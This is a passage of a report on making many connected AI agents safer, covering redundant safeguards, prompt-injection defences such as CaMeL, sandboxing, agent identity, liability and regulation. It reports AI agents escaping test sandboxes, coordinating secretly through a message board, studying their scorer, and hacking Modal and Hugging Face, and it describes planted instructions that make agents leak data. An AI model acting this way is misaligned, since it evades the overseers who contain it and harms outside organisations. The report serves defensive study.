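Defenders can also put several safeguards in front of one system. If three safeguards each miss 10% of attacks independently, the three together miss only 0.1%. But if a fifth of each safeguard's misses come from a blind spot that all safeguards share, 2% of attacks get past any number of safeguards, and three together miss about 2.1%.

More guards can even make a site less secure. In *The Problem of Redundancy Problem* (2004), the political scientist Scott Sagan warned against responding to the September 11 attacks by simply hiring more guards for American nuclear sites. Ghaffarzadegan's *How a System Backfires* (2008) explains one of Sagan's reasons with aircraft engines. A spare engine helps if another one stops, but each engine might also catch fire and destroy the plane. Past some point, the added risk of fire outweighs the benefit of another spare.

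A guard who joins the attackers is like an engine that catches fire. The last column of this table assumes that the guards' misses are independent and that each guard has a 0.5% chance of joining the attackers and letting them in.

| Guards | Attacks missed if misses are independent | If a fifth of misses are shared | If a guard can also change sides |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| 2 | 1% | 2.7% | 2.0% |
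| 3 | 0.1% | 2.1% | 1.6% |
| 10 | 1 in 10 billion | 2.0% | 4.9% |

With these invented figures, three guards are the best number, and ten are worse than two. Because the guards share a blind spot, those after the first few add almost no protection, but each one still adds to the risk of betrayal.

Sagan also thought that guards might relax because they expected others to do the work. *With safety and security, more can be less* (Norman, 2004) gives the example of NASA's Genesis spacecraft, which crashed, apparently because its switches were upside down, even though more than 100 people had taken part in reviews. Norman suspects that having so many reviewers was part of the problem. AI agents do not get bored or lazy as people do, but in Anthropic's experiment where facts were divided among them, they too went along when the others seemed to agree.

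Sagan's other concern was overcompensation, in which people take more risks because they feel protected. An operator might give an agent access to the company's bank account because another AI is watching it, and end up less safe than if the agent had neither the access nor the watcher. Norman adds that conscientious employees often get around safeguards that slow their work, such as by propping open a locked door. Adding a fifth approval step to an agent's work could lead employees to get around that too.

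Bunn (2004), in *Thinking about How Many Guards Will Do the Job*, accepted that these effects were possible but objected that nobody knew how strong they were. In one of Sagan's examples, a lone guard is 75% effective, and each additional guard makes every guard 15 percentage points less effective. Total protection then peaks at about 84% with two guards and falls to zero with six. If each new guard instead reduces the others' effectiveness by 15% of its current level, protection peaks at about 92% with five guards and declines slowly after that. If the reduction is 5%, protection rises to nearly 100%. The same concern can therefore support either limiting guards or adding more, depending on how much each new guard reduces the others' effectiveness, which neither Sagan nor Bunn had measured.

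Bunn also gave reasons why more guards might be better than the simple formula suggests. Guards are more likely to fight if they expect to win, and may run away if they feel hopelessly outnumbered. One traitor among five guards facing three attackers is a serious problem, but one among 20 may hardly matter. A larger force can also require two people to be present for any critical task, so that no single traitor can cause a disaster.

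The number of traitors who can do harm without being stopped therefore matters more than the total number. Ghaffarzadegan found something similar in a simulation where managers kept hiring guards without improving their ability to check them. Security rose at first, then fell before reaching the desired level, because the larger force was easier to infiltrate. The simulation used no real data, so it shows how hiring could backfire but not how often it does.

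### When the guards are AI systems

An AI system that protects a network usually needs wide permissions and access to a lot of material, which makes it a valuable target. An attacker who takes it over might be able to switch off alarms or lock out the operators. The system is also especially exposed to planted text because it has to read suspicious messages. Even without an attacker, a faulty safeguard can do enormous damage, as CrowdStrike's update did.

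A defender might also join the side it is supposed to resist, as human guards have done. The American Academy of Arts and Sciences' *A Worst Practices Guide to Insider Threats* discusses the Indian prime minister Indira Gandhi, whose security unit kept its Sikh bodyguards after a violent crackdown on Sikh separatists in 1984. Two of the bodyguards killed her that October. They had passed their security checks, but the crackdown gave them a new motive that those checks could not have detected.

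One advantage of AI guards over human ones is that operators can test many copies in the same situation before relying on them. A serious disadvantage is that if one copy would change sides in a particular situation, the others probably would too. Suppose that ten guards each have a 0.5% chance of changing sides and that an attack succeeds only if at least six do. If the guards decide independently, the attack has about a 3 in a trillion chance of succeeding. If all ten are copies that always decide alike, the chance is 0.5%, the same as with one guard.

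In METR's investigation of the Hugging Face attack, the model that read most of the records often adopted the attackers' viewpoint, which is a small, real example of a watcher losing its independence. A model that had not taken part in the attack might have judged the attackers more critically. But the attackers had run on two different models and still worked together.

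## Technical conditions that would make many systems safer

Besides adding AI guards, engineers can protect many systems by changing how the systems themselves work. The earlier examples depended on five quantities: the chance of a breach, the number of usable connections, the reproduction number, the share of risk from common causes, and the harm one breach can do. A measure that greatly reduces one of these may leave the others unchanged, and nearly every measure makes agents slower or less useful.

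### Limiting the harm of one breach

Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* divides an agent's risk into how likely a failure is and how much damage it could do. Better training and safeguards have made failures less likely, but the possible damage grows as agents gain abilities and access. Anthropic now routinely gives Claude enough access to take down an internal company service, a level of access it would have rejected outright a year earlier.

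Least privilege limits the damage by giving each agent only the rights its task needs, and it can do this with little loss of usefulness. *Where Agent Defenses Fail* (Singh and Srinivasa, 2026) cites results for Progent, a system that checks every action against fixed rules about which tools an agent may use and with what inputs. On AgentDojo, a set of simulated office, messaging, travel and banking tasks with planted attacks, Progent's rules cut the success rate of attacks from 39.9% to 1.0%, while the share of ordinary tasks that the agent completed fell from 79.4% to 76.3%.

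The rules need to cover what an agent may do within a service, as well as which services it may contact. The Coalition for Secure AI (CoSAI) describes a gym's agent whose permissions specified which part of a booking system it could use, but not whose reservation it could change. CoSAI recommends tying each action to a particular person and resource, and narrowing the permissions each time one agent hands work to another. An agent that may spend $1,000 could then let another agent spend $200, but not $2,000.

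Singh and Srinivasa's own experiments show a similar gap. Their agent had to upload a status report to an approved service, while planted instructions directed it to send a secret there too. A strict sandbox, an isolated environment with no network access, stopped all the attacks, but in the larger set of tests the agent completed only 12 of 24 ordinary runs. When the researchers allowed approved requests, both the reports and the secrets got through. A filter that looked for the secrets preserved all the ordinary work but missed two attacks. In a later test, the system sent only text that matched an approved report. This blocked both attacks but also rejected reports with harmless formatting differences until the researchers adjusted it. These were small tests of one model, but the problem is general, because approving a destination does not make the contents safe.

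Least privilege also cannot stop an attacker from misusing rights that an agent needs, such as a payments agent's right to send money.

### Separating instructions from data

CaMeL, which Debenedetti and colleagues proposed in 2025 as a defence against prompt injection, reduces the chance of a breach by dividing the work between two models, so that the model choosing the actions never reads outsiders' text. *CaMeLoT* (2026), a later design based on it, explains the parts. Suppose a user asks an agent to summarise the web page about lighthouses and email the summary to her sister:

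1. A planning model reads only the user's request. It writes a short program that fetches the page, has it summarised and sends the result to the sister's address.
2. A quarantined model, which has no tools, reads the page and writes the summary.
3. The software running the program stores the summary with tags that record where it came from and who may read it.
4. Before each action, the software checks the tags against a policy. It might refuse to email private data to somebody who has no right to see it.

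Planted text on the page cannot add a step or change the recipient, because the program was complete before either model read the page. It can still change the summary, so the sister might receive the recipe for lemon cake.

The measured loss of usefulness varies widely. Singh and Srinivasa report that CaMeL completed 77% of AgentDojo's tasks in the original evaluation, compared with 84% for an undefended agent. *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026) reports a much larger loss in a rerun on 16 banking tasks, each tried three times with two models. CaMeL completed 67% of the runs on one model and 71% on the other with its policies switched off, but only 37.5% on both with them on. Some tasks became impossible because they required the agent to act on information from an untrusted file. With only 16 tasks, the margin of error on the 37.5% was about 27 percentage points.

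Policies blocked every attack in the completed runs, but about 99% of attacks failed even without them. Much of the protection without policies came from the plan, because in 97 of the 144 combinations of task and attack, the attacker needed an action that the planning model would never include in a plan for the user's request. An operator might therefore get most of the protection without the strictest policies, although attackers who adapted to the design could do better than the benchmark's fixed attacks.

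*The LLMbda Calculus* also tests an alternative that lets the planning model approve particular uses of outside data before it has seen any. With GPT-5.2, an agent using this design completed 75% of the ordinary runs. Across three models, only 2 of 1,296 attacks succeeded. In both, the user had asked the agent to read a file and make the payment it described, and the attacker had replaced the file's contents. Separating instructions from data cannot prevent this kind of attack, because the user has told the agent to follow instructions contained in the data.

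### Making connections less useful to attackers

Protecting each agent with CaMeL does not fully protect a team. In *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026) built a team with a coordinator, an agent that read a database and an agent that sent notifications. A user asked the team to send a colleague a summary of job applicants' details. Text planted in the database caused the notification agent to email the details to an outsider as well.

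The database agent and the coordinator had both handled the planted text as untrusted data, but the coordinator put it into a message to the notification agent, which treated the whole message as its user's instructions. Peters-Gill and colleagues proved that any team of two or more agents has this weakness if any tool returns untrusted data and agents can use one tool's results in a request to another. In such a team, some request will let the untrusted data change an agent's plan.

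Their solution, multi-CaMeL, gives every message between agents separate fields for instructions and data. Only the instructions reach the receiving agent's planning model, and the data keeps its tags. Peters-Gill and colleagues tested five models on 949 attack cases each. On average, attacks succeeded 12.9% of the time without CaMeL, 0.2% when each agent had its own protection, and never with multi-CaMeL. The success rate without CaMeL varied widely between models and was 36.1% on GPT-4.1 but zero on GPT-5.5.

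On a separate set of 112 professional tasks, giving each agent CaMeL lowered the success rate by an average of 21.6 percentage points. For the two strongest models, GPT-5.5 and Fable 5, the drop was 13.4 points. Multi-CaMeL lowered the rate by another 3.2 points on average but by less than one point for those two models, so protecting the connections may reduce performance less as models improve. All these tests ran without policies on how agents could use data, and adding them could lower success rates further.

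Operators can also remove connections. If an operator divides 100 fully connected agents into ten groups of ten and lets only one agent in each group contact the other groups, the number of connections falls from 4,950 to 495. An attacker who takes over an ordinary agent can then directly reach nine others instead of 99. Work between groups becomes slower, and the ten linking agents become more valuable targets. Segmentation fails if the groups can all write to a shared service, as OpenAI's supposedly isolated agents could.

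### Closed and partly closed markets

*Distributional AGI Safety* (Tomašev, Franklin et al., 2025) applies segmentation to whole economies of agents. It proposes markets in which agents trade services while separated from the open internet, the real financial system and critical infrastructure. A closed market would let nothing in or out. A partly closed one would admit outside information through approved gateways, and people would check payments, messages and code before they took effect outside.

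Firewalls would also divide the market internally. An agent that runs code would have to go through a slow, monitored gateway to call one that holds data. Each agent would register a role that determined its rights. The market would hide the details of its monitoring from the agents, which seems sensible given how hard the agents in the Hugging Face attack studied their scorer.

The main difficulty is what Tomašev and colleagues call the leakage problem. A market is economically valuable because it affects the outside world, but every channel through which it does so could also let harm out. Human checks would also be expensive. If 1,000 agents each took ten consequential actions a day and each check lasted one minute, the market would need about 21 full-time reviewers. Tomašev and colleagues accept that a capable system might overwhelm or manipulate them.

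*Virtual Agent Economies* (2025) suggests that the right boundary depends on the sector. Agents for high-risk work might have to pass tests in a closed market first, while low-risk agents might not. These are proposals, and Tomašev and colleagues recommend starting with prototypes for narrow uses.

### Slowing an outbreak and stopping it

Rate limits lower the reproduction number, *R*, by reducing the number of contacts an agent makes before clean-up. In the earlier example where clean-up took ten days, a limit of one new contact a day instead of two would lower *R* from 1.2 to 0.6. A warning in agents' instructions also lowers *R*, but by reducing the chance of transmission at each contact. A limit on new contacts doesn't affect work with familiar partners, but it would severely hamper an agent whose job is to answer strangers. Tomašev and colleagues also suggest a small charge for each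 interaction, which would make mass messaging expensive. Neither rate limits nor charges stop an attack that needs only one message.

Automatic halts let clean-up start sooner, but false alarms also trigger them. If each of 10,000 agents had a 0.1% chance of causing a false alarm on a given day, a system that stopped completely at every alarm would stop about ten times a day. Tomašev and colleagues therefore propose graded "circuit breakers", which would first slow particular agents or parts of a market and would pause everything only in an emergency.

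An alarm is also of little use if nobody acts on it. On 27 June 2026, a security tool alerted OpenAI to suspicious network activity. According to OpenAI, responders traced this to a hacking test whose agents were using a server as a message board, but the staff on call advised that there was no need to stop the test. More than a week later, a server outage led OpenAI to erase the agents' first message board.

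OpenAI has since changed its rules and now aims to notify staff within 30 minutes of a monitor flagging worrying activity. For the most severe alerts, it expects staff to pause the activity if they cannot establish within another 30 minutes that the alarm is false. Agents can do a lot in that hour. When the agents started their second board, they posted about 400 messages an hour. OpenAI eventually wants severe problems to trigger a shutdown automatically.

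Online services could also block agents without blocking people. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (Chan, Wei and colleagues, 2025) proposes separate channels for agents' traffic. If self-copying text began to spread, a service could suspend the agents' channel and keep the human one open. This would work only if most agents used the agents' channel. Services could encourage them to use it by giving it higher rate limits, but agents are getting better at using websites made for people.

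### Knowing whose agent it is

Many of these measures are easiest to apply when one organisation runs all the agents. Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026), in *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, point out that an organisation loses control over part of the system when its agents join a platform shared with others, and loses more control when they operate on the open internet. On the open internet, an operator cannot reset someone else's agent and may not know whom to contact about it.

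Chan and colleagues propose three kinds of identification. Identity binding would link an agent to a person or company, whose name a trusted intermediary could hold and reveal only when necessary. Certificates would record claims about an agent, such as which tools it can use. An agent ID would identify one running instance of an agent and could link it to any further agents it created. These measures would mainly speed up the clean-up after an incident and help others decide which agents to trust.

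IDs would not stop prompt injection, because an agent that obeys planted text still has a valid ID. Attackers could steal IDs or use them to find valuable targets, and losing anonymity could discourage whistleblowers. Certificates can also mislead. Chan and colleagues cite evidence that websites certified by the privacy company TRUSTe were significantly less trustworthy than sites without its certificate. IDs also need wide adoption to be useful, whereas a way to undo an agent's actions helps even if only one operator has it.

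*Who Owns This Agent?* (2026) describes a way to trace agents without registering them all, in which an investigator exposes an agent to a distinctive piece of text and the company supplying the model searches its records for that text. Detection was nearly perfect when nobody tried to evade it, and a subtler version also withstood attempts to filter or rewrite the text. But the method can't identify someone who runs downloaded weights privately, because no supplier has records of that use. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) describes infrastructure for detecting and remedying agents' harmful behaviour as less mature.

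### Barriers that fail separately

In August 2026 OpenAI set out to ensure that a single compromise "does not, by itself" give unauthorised access to the internet or other internal networks. This would raise the threshold for a serious incident from one breach to at least two.

OpenAI now requires risky code to run inside virtual machines with two separate layers of network limits, one around the sandbox and another across the wider group of computers. It is also isolating, restricting or replacing the services these machines share, and preventing the code inside them from changing its own network limits. It is building tools that use its own models to attack the barriers regularly, because ordinary changes to the system can accidentally open gaps.

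The benefit depends heavily on whether the two layers share a flaw. If each has a 1% chance of failing in a year and they fail independently, both fail in the same year 0.01% of the time. If a tenth of each layer's risk comes from a shared cause, the figure is about 0.11%, which is eleven times higher but still much lower than the 1% for one layer alone. Separate software and separate administrators' passwords would make shared failures less likely, as a variety of models can. OpenAI reports that the work has brought significant costs and delays to its research.

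Instructions and supervision can also make an agent less likely to attack a barrier at all. In a test that OpenAI created after the incident, ChatGPT's usual set-up reduced attacks on infrastructure more than a hundredfold. OpenAI calls its experiments preliminary and reports a similar drop for its coding agent, Codex, compared with the shorter, generic instructions it gives research models. A hundredfold reduction can still leave a substantial risk across many runs. If agents attacked infrastructure in 20% of runs before and 0.2% afterwards, the chance of at least one attack in 1,000 runs would be 86%. Anyone who runs a model's weights privately can also leave out these instructions.

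### Whether stronger sandboxes are enough

Ajeya Cotra of METR, who helped investigate the Hugging Face attack, calls it a "losing battle" to focus only on securing test environments. In Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026), she argues that agents will be much more capable in six months and will search hard for holes if their motives stay the same. She wants developers, researchers and governments to agree on standards that would remove models' motivation to cheat.

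Tests of ordinary virtual machines support her concern. Schneier (2026), in *Using a VM to Contain an AI Agent*, quotes a Trail of Bits researcher who found that GPT-5.6-Cyber could escape them often enough to remove all doubt. The researcher concluded that standard virtual machines have too much attack surface to contain such a model, and that even supporting a display adds to it.

Other specialists place more blame on the people who built the test environments. Experts cited in Axios' *Humans are leaving the door wide open for AI hacking* (2026) attributed the incidents at OpenAI and Anthropic to preventable weaknesses. Security leaders cited in Axios' *AI agents have a history of escaping tests* (2026) said such breakouts were not new, but were surprised that AI companies lacked the controls to see them in real time.

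In *Is sandboxing sufficient to contain rogue agents?*, the cryptographer Matthew Green (2026) tries to judge these arguments. The history he recounts includes some avoidable mistakes. An OpenAI team saw an agent using the message board in late May but did not act, and the company later rebuilt the server without fixing an operating system flaw that had been public for weeks.

But Green also describes a problem that isolating each agent better would not solve. In a passage quoted by Willison (2026), he notes that email, Slack or shared documents could connect personal agents, just as a shared store of software connected OpenAI's sandboxed agents, and that these connections would give a worm what it needs.

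Cotra's argument and the case for better engineering concern different parts of the same risk. Suppose 10% of agents try to escape and 1% of those attempts succeed, so 0.1% of agents get out. If better hacking skills raise the success rate to 10%, operators can keep the risk at 0.1% by making the barriers ten times harder to pass or by lowering the share of agents that attempt escape to 1%. Defenders can use the same improved models to find and fix flaws, and they can remove features an agent doesn't need. This makes hardening more promising than "losing battle" suggests, at least for a fixed and simple sandbox.

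However, useful agents need openings in the barriers around them, and those openings keep changing. Relying on barriers alone would be risky, especially as a single successful escape can reach systems outside the operator's control, and so would relying on better motives alone while tests measure them so imperfectly. In *Forget the sandbox* (Sabin, 2026), Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, made a related demand for contained systems whose behaviour people can observe and whose limits they can test.

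### The three-agent office again

In the office described earlier, a stranger's false conference dinner passed through the email and calendar agents and led the payments agent to pay a deposit of up to $5,000. The measures affect this path differently:

| Measure | Effect on the false dinner | What remains possible |
|---|---|---|
| A separate virtual machine for each agent | None, because every step uses a permitted route | The full payment |
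| Deposits only to approved venues, up to $500 | The stranger's account receives nothing | A false booking at a real venue |
| A separate calendar for events from strangers' emails | The dinner reaches the calendar agent only if an employee accepts it | A convincing invitation |
| CaMeL in each agent separately | The request for a deposit can still pass as a trusted instruction | The full payment |
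| Tags that follow data between agents, with a policy on payments | The payments agent asks the manager before using untrusted details | A manager who approves without checking |
| Agent IDs | The payments agent confirms who sent the request, and pays | The full payment, but with a better record |
| One deposit a day | The first payment goes through | Up to $5,000 a day until someone notices |

The approved list prevents a stranger's email from sending a deposit to the stranger's bank account, provided that no agent can add venues to the list. The separate calendar and the tags also protect the firm from false bookings, but they take more of its employees' time. Unless the calendar records who made each entry, genuine events will be tagged untrusted like the false dinner, and the manager will have to approve their deposits too.

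This protection could still work with many more agents. If the firm added fifty and the payments agent remained the only one able to spend money, the manager's work would grow with the number of deposits, not the number of agents. But if even one of the fifty had direct access to the bank account, it could bypass the check.

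## Rules and institutions that would make many systems safer

The firm with three agents has a reason to check its deposits, because it loses the money if it doesn't. Operators have much less reason to prevent harm to other people. Suppose a breach would cost an operator $100,000 and everyone else $900,000, and a safeguard would remove a 20% yearly chance of that breach. The safeguard is worth $200,000 a year to society but only $20,000 to the operator. If the safeguard costs $50,000 a year, an operator that considers only its own losses will not buy it.

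### How the efforts of many operators combine

Whether more operators make this problem worse depends on how their efforts add up. The economist Jack Hirshleifer distinguished three cases in 1983, and Varian, in *System Reliability and Free Riding*, applied them to computer systems:

- Weakest link: safety depends on the least careful party. If several companies hold the same model's weights, a thief needs only the one with the worst security.
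- Best shot: safety depends on the most careful party. If one defender finds a flaw in a widely used program, everyone can install the fix.
- Total effort: safety depends on the sum of what everyone does. Whether a self-copying text dies out depends roughly on how many agents their operators have protected.

Suppose three operators would each lose $1 million if a system they share failed, and *x* units of effort reduce the chance of failure to e^(−*x*). A unit costs the first operator $10,000, the second $20,000 and the third $50,000. When the chance of failure is *q*, a little more effort reduces each operator's expected loss by *q* × $1 million per unit. An operator therefore stops adding effort once *q* falls to its own unit cost divided by $1 million, which is 1% for the first operator, 2% for the second and 5% for the third.

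| How efforts combine | Chance of failure if each decides alone | Chance that is best for all three |
|---|---|---|
| Weakest link | 5% | 2.7% |
| Best shot or total effort | 1% | 0.33% |

In the weakest-link case, the third operator stops at 5%, and the other two match it because any further effort would be wasted. The operators could also settle on a worse outcome if each expected the others to do little. In the other two cases, the first operator does all the work and the others free-ride.

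Adding a fourth operator whose effort costs $100,000 a unit doubles the chance of failure in the weakest-link case to 10% and leaves it at 1% in the other cases. Varian found more generally that when costs vary, adding parties tends to make weakest-link systems less reliable and total-effort systems more reliable.

In Varian's weakest-link case, adding operators does not by itself reduce safety. If all operators had the same costs of care and the same losses from failure, they could reach the level of care that was best for the group, whatever its size. A large group is dangerous because it is more likely to include someone who has high costs of care or loses little from a failure. The model also assumes that the operators together bear all the losses. When outsiders are also harmed, operators take too little care in all three cases.

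### When a neighbour's breach arrives anyway

An operator may also neglect its own protection because others neglect theirs. *Interdependent Security* (Kunreuther and Heal, 2003) begins with the example of an airline that can screen the bags it checks in but may still receive a dangerous bag on a transfer from an airline that didn't screen it.

Suppose two operators' agents are connected. Each operator has a 20% yearly chance of a direct breach, which it can remove by spending $180,000. A breach at either operator always reaches the other, even if the other has invested, and costs each of them $1 million. The table gives each operator's expected yearly cost.

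| | B invests | B does not invest |
|---|---|---|
| A invests | A: $180,000; B: $180,000 | A: $380,000; B: $200,000 |
| A does not invest | A: $200,000; B: $380,000 | A: $360,000; B: $360,000 |

If B does not invest, A would pay $380,000 by investing alone and $360,000 by doing nothing, so A does nothing. B reasons the same way. Each then pays $360,000, twice what it would pay if both invested. If both invested, neither would gain by backing out, so the two operators might need only a credible promise from each other.

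Each additional unprotected neighbour weakens an operator's incentive to invest in protection, because the investment helps only in years when no breach arrives from elsewhere. Protection is worth $160,000 a year to an operator with one unprotected neighbour, about $66,000 with five, and about $2,300 with 20. Kunreuther and Heal found that in some situations the incentive approaches zero as the number of unprotected parties grows.

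But a rule may not have to bind everyone. In *Interdependent Security*, a later and more general paper, Heal and Kunreuther looked for the smallest group whose investment would make investing worthwhile for all the rest. Suppose there are 11 operators in the example and protection costs $100,000. If seven of them invest, each of the other four has three unprotected neighbours, so protection is worth about $102,000 to it and it invests too. If only six invest, the other five don't.

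These results assume that an operator cannot protect itself against its neighbours. If the $180,000 also paid for tags and checks that stopped a breach from reaching A through the connection, A would pay $180,000 whatever B did, and investing would always be its best choice. Technical barriers between operators can therefore reduce the need for rules.

### Standards, a well-funded defender or liability

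Minimum standards suit the weakest-link case, where helping the least careful operator reduces everyone's risk and giving more money to the most careful one has no effect. If a subsidy cut the third operator's cost from $50,000 to about $27,000 a unit, that operator would choose the level of care that was best for all three.

In the best-shot case, one well-funded defender can do more than a thousand mediocre ones. A government could pay a public body or a software supplier to search common programs for flaws and distribute the fixes. It should choose the defender that can do this at the lowest cost, which may not be the one with the most to lose. The risk is that everyone depends on a single supplier, whose mistake could disrupt many systems at once, as CrowdStrike's faulty update did in 2024.

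When safety depends on the operators' total effort, the remedy is subsidies or liability. If a court made the first operator pay for the others' losses after a failure, that operator would have $3 million at stake instead of $1 million and would reduce the chance of failure to 0.33%. A subsidy covering two-thirds of its safety costs would have the same effect.

Liability needs a different form in the weakest-link case, where everyone has to be careful. If victims always receive full compensation, they have no financial reason to be careful themselves. Varian shows that a negligence rule works better. A court or regulator sets a level of due care, and only those who fall short of it pay for the others' losses. Operators also know from the standard what to expect from one another.

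Liability has two serious weaknesses when the harm could be catastrophic. An operator with $2 million in assets can lose only $2 million, even if its agents could do $100 million of damage. If a unit of safety effort costs $10,000, and the operator stops adding effort when the chance of failure equals that cost divided by its possible loss, it stops at 0.5%. The right level, based on the full damage, is 0.01%. Victims also have to show whose agent caused the harm, and sometimes no single agent did, because the harm came from many actions that were each reasonable.

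Standards can also become outdated. In Varian's model of attack and defence, the attacker gives up if defence costs little relative to what the defender stands to lose. If attack comes to cost less than defence, relative to what each side has at stake, the defender has to do everything it can. AI agents that lower the cost of attacks could therefore make precautions that counted as due care last year inadequate.

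### Which companies the laws reach

Three American states have passed laws for developers of the most capable models. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires them to publish safety frameworks, protects whistleblowers and gives developers 15 days to report a critical safety incident. New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. *New York RAISE Act* (The Paypers, November 2026) reports that it covers developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, gives them 72 hours to report and sets fines of up to $1 million for a first violation. Illinois's SB 315 also takes effect at the start of 2027. *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (from the law firm Morrison Foerster, July 2026) describes it as the first state law to require annual independent audits of large developers, beginning in 2028.

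These laws are fairly well suited to the risk of weight theft, since few companies hold the most powerful closed models and the laws can apply to most of them. They are poorly suited to ordinary agents because their duties fall on developers, and a firm does not become a developer by buying access to a model and running a thousand agents on it. SB 53's reporting duty also covers developers with revenue below $500 million, but only if they have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, which few small companies can afford.

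Heal and Kunreuther argue that binding some companies can be enough to get the rest to follow. This supports the revenue threshold only if binding the larger companies changes the incentives of the exempt ones too. Better security at OpenAI gives a travel agency little reason to limit what its booking agent can spend.

The European Union's AI Act goes further, requiring developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess serious risks, secure their models and report serious incidents. A voluntary code of practice gives its signatories five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach and two days to report a serious disruption of critical infrastructure. The Act also places duties on operators of "high-risk" systems, such as those used in hiring or to run power grids. Operators must keep the system's logs, assign people to oversee it, and suspend its use and notify the supplier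 if it poses a serious risk. Not all these duties have taken effect. The high-risk category depends on what a system is used for, so an agent with broad access to a company's email and bank account could fall outside it.

Standards written specifically for agents are voluntary so far. In February 2026, the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation started an initiative on agents' security and identity. Reid and colleagues cite 2026 guidance on adopting agents from Australia's signals intelligence agency and its partners in the Five Eyes alliance, which includes the United States. They also warn that suppliers may adopt incompatible standards, and that no institution yet has clear responsibility for making different companies' identity systems work together.

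Voluntary restraint is especially weak when agents compete. Reid and colleagues give the example of agents drawing on a shared resource, where an operator that limits its own agents soon loses out to operators that don't. They point to earlier research on fisheries, pastures and other commons, which people have sustained with monitoring, enforceable quotas and penalties that increase with repeated violations.

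### Who can stop an agent

Reid and colleagues wrote their August 2026 framework for Australia's industry department. For each risk, it sets out possible measures and identifies who could apply them, which depends on whether the agents are under one authority, several authorities with shared rules, or none in common. It does not recommend policies or prescribe particular measures.

When one organisation runs all the agents, it can apply every measure itself. To intervene, its reviewers need the power to pause work, withdraw an agent's access and reverse its actions. The organisation can also limit how many decisions each reviewer handles and plant known errors to test whether reviewers catch them. Shutting down an agent must also shut down any agents it has started. Time limits on every agent are a backup in case the shutdown signal fails.

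When several organisations share a platform or marketplace, each can stop only its own agents. The others can refuse to deal with a misbehaving agent, and the platform can slow it down, suspend it or pause the whole market. Nobody can count on undoing a completed deal. Reid and colleagues imagine a buyer who authorises an agent to spend up to $20,000, then realises partway through a negotiation that the limit should have been $10,000 and lowers it. The agent checked its limit only at the start, so it agrees to a price above the new limit. The buyer then has to use the marketplace's dispute process.

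The agent should have checked its authority again before committing. The organisations could also agree in advance on a cooling-off period, a shared log that nobody can alter unnoticed, joint tests and a duty to tell one another about incidents. Joint tests matter because no organisation can inspect the others' agents, and the agents may fail only in combination.

When two agents interact on the open internet, there may be nobody with authority over both. An operator can limit its own agent to a narrow task, or join others in using voluntary standards and shared registries. Either way, Reid and colleagues advise the operator to assume that any unknown agent might be hostile.

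An organisation may not know which of these situations it is in. For example, a customer-service system that appears to be under one authority no longer is when a customer sends an agent to talk to it, because the company doesn't control that agent. For now, few companies connect agents across organisations on purpose. Those that Reid and colleagues consulted in 2026 mostly used agents internally or gave them narrow tasks, so much of the scheme for shared authority is untested.

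### Three warnings at OpenAI

Even complete authority over every agent helps little if warnings do not reach somebody who will act on them. OpenAI ran all the agents that attacked Hugging Face and could have stopped them at any time. In late May 2026, the internal team that noticed the agents' message board also saw agents reaching the internet without permission. After the alert of 27 June, on-call staff let the test continue. On 5 July, after the server had failed, responders opened a security incident and found that somebody had gained administrator control of the server.

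They took the server offline and closed the holes they knew about, and the tests resumed on 7 July. According to OpenAI, the leaders responsible for the response did not know about the message board or how much communication between agents mattered. The agents were back on the internet on 8 July. On 9 July they broke into a customer's application on the cloud platform Modal, and on 11 July they began extracting secrets from Hugging Face.

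OpenAI said in its technical report that some signals could have triggered an earlier response, and in its summary that they should have. The Next Web's headline, *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach*, goes further than that. It is less certain that an earlier response would have prevented the attack, because the July repairs failed too. But responders who knew that agents had been cooperating since May would have had a much stronger reason to keep the tests switched off.

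Information also moved slowly between the two companies. Hugging Face announced on 16 July that autonomous agents had attacked it. Willison recounts in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* that OpenAI contacted Hugging Face to ask whether OpenAI was affected too. On 20 July OpenAI asked for help cancelling some stolen Hugging Face credentials, learned that Hugging Face had already cancelled them, and realised that both companies were investigating the same incident.

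Legal reporting deadlines of 72 hours or 15 days would have made little difference in July, because OpenAI disclosed its involvement on 21 July, a day after making the connection. They could have mattered a great deal in May. If the first sign of agents reaching the internet on 26 May had counted as a reportable incident, a report would have been due by 29 May under a 72-hour rule and by 10 June under a 15-day rule.

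A near miss probably would not count as a critical safety incident under SB 53, whose definition mostly requires death, injury or catastrophic harm. The definition also includes a model that deceives its developer to get around controls, but only if this shows a materially greater catastrophic risk. Requiring reports of near misses is therefore more useful than shortening the reporting deadline. Reid and colleagues find that public databases mostly contain failures that have already caused visible harm, while companies keep quiet about the smaller ones they discover internally. Confidential reporting might encourage companies to share those.

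### Deciding in advance when to stop

Under OpenAI's new 30-minute rule for the most severe alerts, staff would have to show that an alert was false to let a test continue, whereas in June they needed a reason to stop the test. OpenAI is also specifying which warning signs staff must pass on (including unauthorised coordination between agents), which teams must respond, and who may stop a run or approve its restart. It is working on a way to end tests automatically if nobody responds to an alert.

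The rule still relies on a monitor to classify the alert as severe. A port scan or a strange note on a server might not qualify. Staff under pressure to finish a test could also be too quick to dismiss an alert as false, although OpenAI's technical report says they must be able to determine conclusively that it is.

OpenAI has already paused some work because of a commitment it made in advance. Its Preparedness Framework, an internal policy, required it to pause a model's development if the model reached a "Critical" level of cybersecurity risk. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reports that the company's unreleased Astra model reached that level, and that the resulting pause was the first time OpenAI had paused any AI development over safety. The pause is encouraging, but OpenAI wrote the policy, judged whether the model had reached that level and decided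 when the danger had passed.

Outside audits could test such judgements if the auditor chooses what to examine. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI asked METR and Redwood Research to look only at events from 7 to 13 July. That period includes the attack but none of the three missed warnings. When other AI executives demanded more details in July, OpenAI promised a technical report without giving a date, according to Fortune's *AI executives demand OpenAI release more details* (2026). It published the report 36 days after its first disclosure. Public officials can compel companies to disclose more. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* reports that Alabama's attorney general sent OpenAI a subpoena and that other states' attorneys general asked it to preserve documents.

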